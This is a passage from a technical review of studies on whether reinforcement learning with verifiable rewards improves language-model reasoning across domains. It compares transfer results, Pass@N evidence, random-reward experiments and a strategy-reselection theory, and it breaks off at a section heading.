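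The study drew 3,000 examples from each domain and trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each set separately and on a mixture of all six. It handled formatting more carefully than most. Each run continued until its scores stopped rising, to get past the early phase in which a model merely learns to follow the instructions, and the reward did not depend on the special tags in the prompt. Checkpoint selection slightly favours transfer, because the study kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average across all 13 test tasks, including those outside the training domain.

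Performance on mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model trained on, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Training on other domains raised scores considerably on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, much less on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all on the hardest tests, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved much like the smaller one, except that its performance on tables improved modestly after training on other domains.

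Cheng and colleagues publish these transfer results as colour maps, but their comparison of finished models gives a sense of the size of the gap. Guru-7B trained on all six domains, and Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, which other groups had built from the same Qwen2.5-7B, concentrated on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Guru-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | SimpleRL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
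| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| CruxEval, predicting inputs (simulation) | 61.7 | 69.4 | 56.3 |

Models trained on mathematics still scored near zero on zebra puzzles. Even the 32-billion-parameter versions of the two mathematics models scored 0.5 and 1.2. The results for simulation are less clear, because one of the mathematics models beat Guru at predicting a program's input.

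Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. They suggest that Qwen's pre-training covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so the network already has the relevant skills and almost any reinforcement learning will bring them out. Logic puzzles and simulation are rarer in the pre-training text, so the model has to learn those skills from examples in the domain itself. They support this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with Guru-7B by the 64th attempt, which suggests that training had made existing solutions more frequent. On zebra puzzles, the trained models stayed ahead.

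This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Qwen's developers have not released the pre-training data, so the researchers could not count how much of each domain it contains. The domains that failed to gain also differ in other ways. They were harder for the base model, and several require unusual output. For example, logic answers must be lists inside special tags, and simulation answers must exactly match a block of structured data. Format can't be the whole explanation, because table questions use the same boxed answers and checking program as mathematics, yet gained little at 7 billion parameters. But tables also fit the pre-training account badly, since Cheng and colleagues themselves call tabular data "ubiquitous".

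They also found that the difficulty of the mathematics problems affects performance in other domains. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either all of their mathematics problems or a filtered set without the easy ones. The model trained on the harder set scored higher on AIME (21.7 instead of 15.8) but lower on HumanEval (73.1 instead of 82.3, after a sudden drop about 100 steps into training) and HiTab (53.5 instead of 56.5). Its score on MultiHiertt, a harder test on tables, was 3.5 higher. Two groups that both report training "on mathematics" can therefore get different transfer to code because they filtered their problems differently.

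The model trained on the mixture of all six domains usually matched the single-domain models on their own tests. This is useful to developers but isn't evidence of transfer, because the mixture included every test domain except the two held-out general benchmarks.

### Puzzles and mathematics

Li and colleagues report that training on mathematics improves performance on logic puzzles, and vice versa. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and logic grids similar to zebra puzzles. After mathematics training, the pretrained model's average score on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1 to 22.4.

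Much of this gain is suspect. The pretrained network started at 0.27 on the zebra test and scored between 21 and 35 after training on any single dataset, including code. The instruct model started at 31.5 and slipped to 29.7 and 29.4 after the two kinds of mathematics training. If mathematics taught the logic that zebra puzzles need, the instruct model should have improved too. More likely, the pretrained network learned to fill in the grid in a form the scorer accepts. This explanation is also consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that mathematics models stayed near zero on a zebra test they generated themselves.

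Knights and Knaves is better evidence. The instruct model, which could already present answers properly, improved from 10.1 to 25.0 after training on DeepScaleR and to 24.3 after training on Countdown.

In the other direction, training on Knights and Knaves raised the pretrained model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4 and the instruct model's from 69.0 to 73.2. The instruct model's smaller gain is probably closer to the amount of reasoning that transferred. Li and colleagues also point to AIME, where the pretrained model's score rose from 10 to 20, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30, and elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 10.

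Training on logic grids alone could also do harm. The instruct model's Countdown score fell from 24.4 to 2.5, although it improved at first. Li and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the grids' fixed format.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. It introduces a library of more than 100 programs that generate unlimited puzzles and exercises with automatically checkable answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category at a time, tested it on others, and averaged each result over three runs. The table gives the starting score and the change in points, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

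| Tested on | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Cognition (patterns, spatial puzzles) | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
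| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| ARC (abstract grids) | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |

Thirteen of the 16 combinations improved, which Stojanovski and colleagues regard as strong evidence that RLVR develops transferable reasoning. The games column is a reason for caution. They report that training on games levelled off early and that the model performed poorly on games, but its algebra score nearly doubled. They suggest that it had learned to satisfy constraints, but that is hard to reconcile with its poor performance on the games that were supposed to teach this skill. The gain may come from something every run teaches. For example, all the runs added a bonus for presenting the answer in the required format, and the researchers note that rewards jumped at the start because the model quickly learned to earn it.

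They also trained on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry and tested on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The Qwen model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt, less than the standard error of 1.2, and 9.7 points on MATH with no examples. This is the pattern one would expect if part of the gain came from knowing what form the answer should take, though the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH.

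### Other kinds of mathematical training

Two more studies compare RLVR with other ways of teaching a model mathematics. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted problems by the main skill each needs, instead of looking at whole benchmarks. The skills were calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling a fact, and finding the mistake in a flawed solution. They then tested the RLVR and SFT models that Huan and colleagues released, along with smaller Qwen3 models trained by the same recipe.

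RLVR changed the five skills fairly evenly, whereas SFT raised some sharply and weakened others. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SFT roughly tripled the score for finding mistakes but pushed case-listing and simulation below the base model's level. SFT on long chains of thought changed the skills more evenly than SFT on short ones, in both mathematics and physics.

Because the 14-billion-parameter models are the same, this is more a closer look at Huan and colleagues' result than an independent confirmation. Bai and colleagues also say that gains from RLVR outside mathematics were limited in absolute terms.

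Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five kinds of training: further pre-training on mathematical text, SFT on science and engineering questions, SFT on short mathematical solutions, SFT on long ones, and reinforcement learning. They tested the models on five mathematics and eight general reasoning benchmarks, the latter including logic, science and common sense.

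Training on short solutions transferred worst. When Zhou and colleagues added short mathematical solutions to the general fine-tuning data for Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned model's GSM8K score rose from 40.7 to 72.4, but it got worse on six of the eight general benchmarks. With further pre-training, DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight over the model it was built from, and Rho-Math, built on Mistral-7B, improved on four.

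Fine-tuning on long solutions worked much better. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics examples, improved by about 10% on GPQA and 12% on LogiQA (a test of logical reading), relative to its starting scores. The two reinforcement-learned models also improved across several tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO also wrote longer answers in other domains, and they attribute the gains to this. If they are right, a model can learn a habit of reasoning at length from several hundred examples by imitation alone, and that habit carries over to other domains.

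### Why the results differ

The gains depend on the starting model. Part of what a pretrained network gains is better presentation of its answers, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. An instruct model has less of this to gain, and a distilled reasoner also already produces long chains of thought. Using the same training data for both, Li and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the pretrained network's puzzle average by 13.4 points and the instruct model's by 4.9. Model family matters too. Nearly all the controlled runs used Qwen models, and the one mathematics run on Llama by Hu and colleagues reversed their results for medicine and code. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a single example, or with random rewards, raised Qwen's mathematics scores but did much less for other families.

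Studies define domains differently. Stojanovski and colleagues count algebra to arithmetic as transfer between domains, but the other studies would put both under mathematics. Cheng and colleagues separate writing a program from predicting its output. Hu and colleagues put law, medicine and fact-checking in one domain and find that training on it does not help within it. Narrower categories make transfer look more common, even if the models behave the same way.

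**Length of training.** Hu and colleagues trained their main models for about 625 steps, and Li and colleagues tested transfer from code after 240, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Longer training may not improve transfer, at least over the range tested here. In the run where Hu and colleagues saved checkpoints, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points at step 100 to 4.7 at step 1,200, while the loss in other domains grew from 0.3 to 1.5. However, Cheng and colleagues cite work in which prolonged training led to strategies that the base model did not produce even in many attempts, and they acknowledge that their own runs were short.

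The largest model any of these groups trained has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer, so the results may not apply to far more capable frontier models. Hu and colleagues argue that size doesn't improve transfer, but their evidence comes from released models of different sizes, and one pair differs in model family as well as size, with a smaller Llama and a larger Qwen.

The table groups the results by training domain and test domain. Numbers are changes in percentage points, and bold marks tests in the training domain. The figures for Hu and colleagues are equal-weight averages calculated from their published scores, so the largest benchmarks don't dominate. "Knowledge" covers their law, finance, medicine and fact-checking tests.

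| Trained on | Study and starting model | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzles | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hu and colleagues, distilled Qwen 1.5B | **+2.9** | +1.8 | – | Knowledge −1.4 |
| Mathematics | Hu and colleagues, Llama 3B instruct | **+7.2** | −2.3 | – | Knowledge +10.1 |
| Mathematics | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B pretrained | **+25.0** | −3.2 | +13.4 | – |
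| Mathematics | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B instruct | **+15.4** | −5.4 | +4.9 | – |
| Code | Hu and colleagues, distilled Qwen 1.5B | −1.1 | **+0.4** | – | Knowledge −0.8 |
| Code | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B pretrained | −3.3 | **+6.5** | +13.5 | – |
| Code | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B instruct | +1.5 | **+3.4** | +4.0 | – |
| Knowledge | Hu and colleagues, distilled Qwen 1.5B | +1.7 | −0.8 | – | **Knowledge −2.8** |
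| Puzzles | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B pretrained | +7.0 | +3.9 | **+52.9** | – |
| Puzzles | Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B instruct | +6.5 | −1.6 | **+39.1** | – |
| Algorithms | Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen 3B instruct | +15.6 to +29.1 | – | – | – |
| Games | Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen 3B instruct | +6.0 to +21.8 | – | −2.2 to +13.1 | Graphs +2.7 |
| Any one of the six Guru domains | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen 7B and 32B pretrained | Gains, mostly on easier tests | Gains, mostly on easier tests | Little without logic data | Science gains; simulation and tables gain little without their own data |

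## How training changes a model's choice among reasoning strategies

A model that gets better at programming after practising mathematics may have learned a new way of reasoning, or it may be using a workable method it already had more often, say in five attempts out of ten instead of one. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about which of these RLVR does. The answer affects whether improvement across domains is evidence of a general ability, because a model could improve in many domains by choosing differently among methods it learned in pre-training.

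### The dispute over new and existing reasoning

Most of the argument turns on Pass@N. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large N, even a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts as solved, since the chance that 1,024 attempts all fail is about 0.003%. Pass@N at large N therefore approximates the range of problems that the model can solve at all.

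Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR widens that range. They took models that other groups had trained by RLVR, mostly on mathematics, and sampled N answers per problem from each model and its base. The trained models were ahead at N = 1, but as N grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at N = 128. Results on coding and visual mathematics problems were similar. In the team's own training run, Pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while Pass@256 fell.

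A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, with at least one sound chain of thought for 24, and the trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound chain for 23. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the coding results, because a program has to pass its tests.

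They also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's answers, because those answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that it assigned their tokens high probability on average. This evidence is thin, since it comes from 16 answers to each of two AIME problems, and an average over a long answer can hide a few very improbable tokens where the solution takes an unusual turn. Their comparison with distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) is more persuasive. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model as N grew, so the test can detect a wider range when there is one.

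Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, arguing that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with heavy sampling. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles the two conclusions through controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning raised Pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Pre-training covers mathematics and code heavily, and in those domains Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not widen the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results on zebra puzzles.

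### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correctness, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checkers. Under GRPO, random rewards give every kind of answer an average advantage of zero, so they can't have steered the model toward better methods. The gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

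Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clip on the probability ratio, which they think amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Others suspect contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pre-training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which replicated the experiment, adds that the base model's starting accuracy is probably an underestimate because the prompt format didn't suit it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers inside the network and reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the 14-billion-parameter model that Huan and colleagues used.

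*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, noting that the evidence for it comes only from test sets such as MATH500 and that the training data in the paper's own experiments does not appear among Qwen's listed sources. It argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, in which the strength of the starting model matters most, and treats the question as open.

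On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B often reasons by writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training with correct rewards made it do so less often, while random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect. The researchers think correct rewards moved the model toward reasoning in ordinary language. This change of strategy required information about which answers were right. However, the Qwen models used in most studies of transfer can score higher on an old benchmark without changing strategy.

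### The same training applied to two models

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tracks transfer, Pass@N and choice of strategy in the same models. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues used. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, and at each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems. They also trained another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems.

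| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma base | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| DELTA (programming) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
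| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
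| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

After training on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks. Model family may not fully explain the difference, since Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not.

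The Qwen column is also a check on the experiment by Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model and nearly the same data. Their RLVR model improved on all twelve benchmarks, but the Berkeley model got worse on IFEval and HaluEval. On ACPBench, training raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4 in the Huan study, a gain of 55 points, and from 54.3 to 66.1 in the Berkeley study, a gain of 12. The trained models scored almost the same and the base scores were far apart, which suggests that most of the gain in the Huan study came from formatting.

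Some of the losses come from the trained model's behavior rather than from a scorer failing to find the answer. In one HaluEval question, the model must judge whether a proposed answer contains false information. The proposed answer is that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the background text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The base model correctly flagged the error, and the trained model, answering in the same yes-or-no format, missed it. In a ToolUse example, the base model made one correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, then simulated further interaction and repeated its calls, so the scorer marked it wrong.

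Adding 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2. This is better evidence of transfer from code to mathematics than the single-domain runs of Hu and Li, though it compares only two runs.

Both models also received SFT on 40,000 worked answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma then got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten of them. The Berkeley group suggests that answers from a Qwen model suit another Qwen model better. Formatting probably explains some of the losses, since both SFT models scored 0.0 on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no answers.

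### What 1,024 attempts reveal

The group then sampled 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The table gives the scores before and after training on mathematics alone. BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Benchmark | Qwen Pass@1 | Qwen Pass@1024 | Gemma Pass@1 | Gemma Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
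| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

On MATH500 and AIME 2024, both models show the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. On BoxNet, where the base models rarely succeed, both models solved a wider range of problems after training, as we would expect from the prolonged-training work. The GPQA figures are of little use because the questions are multiple-choice and 1,024 guesses will usually include the right option.

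The AIME results are fragile. Qwen's 2024 loss comes from two counting problems. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of them three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. The 2025 gain comes from two others that the base model never solved, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once. Neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.5 for each).

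Other changes are far too large to be sampling noise. On one CodeContests problem, the base Qwen model was right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least one of which sorted the inputs first. After training on mathematics and code, every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. On another problem, the same training raised its number of correct attempts from 0 to 74. Gemma's correct attempts on one BoxNet puzzle rose from 0 to 749. Across BoxNet, Gemma had fewer correct attempts but solved more puzzles at least once, so its Pass@1 fell while its Pass@1024 rose.

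### Counting strategies

The Berkeley group compared Qwen's answers before and after training on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 answers per question from each version. A language model (GPT-5.6-Luna) described the main strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions for each question without being told which version had written an answer or whether it was correct. A second model checked the labels. Exhaustive search and algebraic simplification count as different strategies, but answers that differ only in notation, arithmetic mistakes or whether the work is by hand or in code count as the same one.

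After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.78 to −0.38). One programming question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list whose positions are at least a given distance apart. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight searched a sorted list by repeated halving (binary search), six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

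After training, 487 of the model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still have been capable of these strategies, since one that it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time (0.95^16). A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies absent from the first, so 12.7% is better treated as an upper limit on the share of answers with new strategies than as an estimate. The count covers only Qwen and depends on a language model's judgement of whether two strategies differ.

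### Selection and execution as separate steps

To explain these results, the Berkeley group built a mathematical model in which answering has two stages. The language model first selects a strategy z from a fixed library, given the problem x, and then produces an answer y using that strategy:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model selects strategy z for problem x, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it gives answer y using that strategy. Each problem has a set of valid strategies, M(x). The chance of success is the sum, over these strategies, of the probability of selecting each one times the probability of executing it correctly.

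Training affects an unseen problem x′ through its overlap with each training problem xᵢ. The model represents every problem as a list of numbers, φ(x), and defines the overlap as

c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

which is zero when the two problems have nothing in common in this representation and 1 when they are identical. At any point in training, with π₀ for the probabilities before training and πₜ for those after a time t, the theorem gives

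πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × the product over i of [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

If training doubles a strategy's probability on a practice problem, it also raises that strategy's probability on the new problem, by a factor that depends on the overlap. The probabilities on the new problem then have to be rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose that on a counting problem the base model sets up an equation with probability 0.5, works through cases with probability 0.3 and searches exhaustively with probability 0.2. Training on a similar problem with the same starting probabilities has moved that problem's probabilities to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. If the overlap between the two problems is 0.5, the new problem's weights are 0.5 × √1.2, 0.3 × √1.2 and 0.2 × √0.2. After rescaling, its probabilities are 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09, whereas with no overlap they would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

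If training continues indefinitely, the outcome is simpler. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of the training problems on which it is valid, and let S be the set of strategies with the highest total. The probabilities on the new problem become

π_RL(z | x′) = π₀(z | x′) / π₀(S | x′) for strategies in S, and 0 for all others

Here π₀(S | x′) is the total base probability of the strategies in S. In the example, let S contain equations and casework, whose base probabilities add up to 0.8:

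| Strategy | Base probability | In S? | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Casework | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.2 | no | 0 |

If the model executes every strategy perfectly, its success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.375 on a problem that only casework can solve, and falls from 0.20 to zero on one that needs exhaustive search. The same update caused both changes without teaching the model a new strategy, although the first looks like transfer and the second like forgetting. Equations remain 1.67 times as probable as casework, so training preserves the base model's preferences among the remaining strategies.

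A strategy can drop out in the limit even if it is valid for nearly all the training problems. Suppose there are ten training problems with an overlap of 0.1 each. If equations and casework are valid for all ten, each strategy has a total of 1.0. If exhaustive search is valid for nine, it has a total of 0.9 and drops out.

The same numbers also produce the crossover in Pass@N. On a benchmark where 80% of the problems need equations and 20% need exhaustive search, Pass@1 rises from 44% to 50%, while Pass@16 falls from 99% to 80% because the trained model never solves the second kind. Training can also raise Pass@N at large N. If S had a total base probability of only 0.02, each strategy in it would become 50 times as probable, and a strategy with a base probability of 0.0005 would rise to 0.025. Pass@1024 on a problem that needs that strategy would rise from 40% to nearly 100%. Training can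 therefore widen the range of problems solved at N = 1,024 without adding any strategies. Pass@N is most sensitive to changes on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts.

The theorem for SFT differs in that SFT reinforces only the strategies shown in the worked examples, whereas RLVR reinforces every strategy that reaches a right answer. If all the examples in the counting case use equations, SFT eventually gives casework a probability of zero, even though casework would also have solved the practice problems. This is a second reason, besides the unfamiliar tokens in another model's text, why SFT would do more damage than RLVR outside the training domain.

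### What the theorem leaves out

This model assumes a finite, fixed library of strategies, each starting with a probability above zero, so new strategies can't appear. The theorem therefore shows that reselection could produce the observed pattern of gains and losses, but it doesn't establish that reselection did.

The model also assumes that the training problems do not overlap (the group says linear independence is enough), that the network could fit every training answer, and that the representation φ stays frozen during training. In a real network, training changes φ too. The limiting result requires a drift penalty that is tiny but not zero. Without one, the group notes, the model collapses onto whichever valid strategy was most probable at the start, so casework would disappear as well. Neither Huan and colleagues nor the Olmo team trained with this penalty.

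To calculate success rates on new problems, the group assumes that training does not change how well the model executes a strategy on them. This is a large omission, because execution can improve with practice and can fail when a familiar strategy is applied to a harder problem. But the assumption agrees with *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, where execution needed practice in the domain itself.

The most serious gap is that the theorem can't yet predict transfer, because that would require knowing the overlaps and valid strategies for real problems. The group compares the theory with its results only qualitatively. Its strategy counts and examples fit the theory, but so would almost any mixture of gains and losses if the overlaps were chosen to suit.

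The group also used the two-stage model to explain how scores grow with computing time. It fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics scores followed the predictions well, but the programming and planning scores were much less predictable. Transfer may therefore depart from its earlier trend as a run continues.

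### Strategies built from smaller steps

Testing whether reinforcement learning can build a missing strategy requires knowing what pre-training contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore trained a small network from scratch on an invented language. The language has 20 letters and a list of rules, such as one that expands b into dff. Contraction reverses a rule, turning dff back into b. Pre-training used long chains of single expansions and contractions, and the later task was to contract a long string to a given letter.

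The network had only 256 tokens for each answer. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would not fit, so the network had to find valid shortcuts. A "macro" contraction merges successive steps, such as turning *bae* directly into *a* instead of first turning *ae* into *c* and then *bc* into *a*. A "parallel" contraction performs independent steps at once. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it.

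On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single contractions. Its use of macros began to increase at about step 5,000, and macros outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. The model had already used most of the macros in its final answers at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing a stock of procedures instead of finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

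Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. They attribute the difference to GRPO also learning from failures. In the earlier group of 4 right and 12 wrong answers, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, its net push is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so GRPO makes it less probable. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the shortcut because it trains only on the right answers.

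Pre-training determined whether networks could develop macros. Networks whose pre-training data contained few consecutive contractions never did so reliably. Neither did a network whose data had the same overall share of contractions as a more successful network's, but fewer consecutive ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pre-training has to supply short sequences of steps, which reinforcement learning then compresses.

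They repeated the test on Qwen3-4B by having it simplify Boolean circuits, which are chains of logical operations. SFT first taught the model to remove one operation at a time, after which it rarely solved problems too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid macro. The model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required (removing an "or" with something that is always false) on 7 of 9 circuits.

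This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce procedures a base model does not have in practice. It does not refute Yue and colleagues outright, because zero successes in 1,024 attempts shows only that a complete solution is very rare, and all its steps were in the pre-training data. The token limit also strongly favoured shorter procedures, and ordinary mathematics training may have no comparable pressure. But the network combined old steps into a new one and then reused it, which a fixed library describes poorly.

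### From pre-training to reinforcement learning in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, followed training from start to finish in chess, where each move can be checked exactly. They pre-trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A network earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

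Networks that predicted human moves with lower error after pre-training scored higher on puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Networks with more pre-training data also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model that the group pre-trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 in every chess run, but in the larger networks Pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

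Shen and colleagues also examined how the probability of each legal move changed. If training only sharpened the network's preferences, raising all the old probabilities to a single power and rescaling them would give the new ones. This rule fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied from position to position. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the network's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the network already ranked first. A move with a probability of 4% was already available to the network before training, so these findings fit reselection if it can differ from one position to another.

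The reasoning traces changed in a similar way. They included more and better candidate moves but did not extend further ahead, and the networks still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

### What reselection means for the two readings

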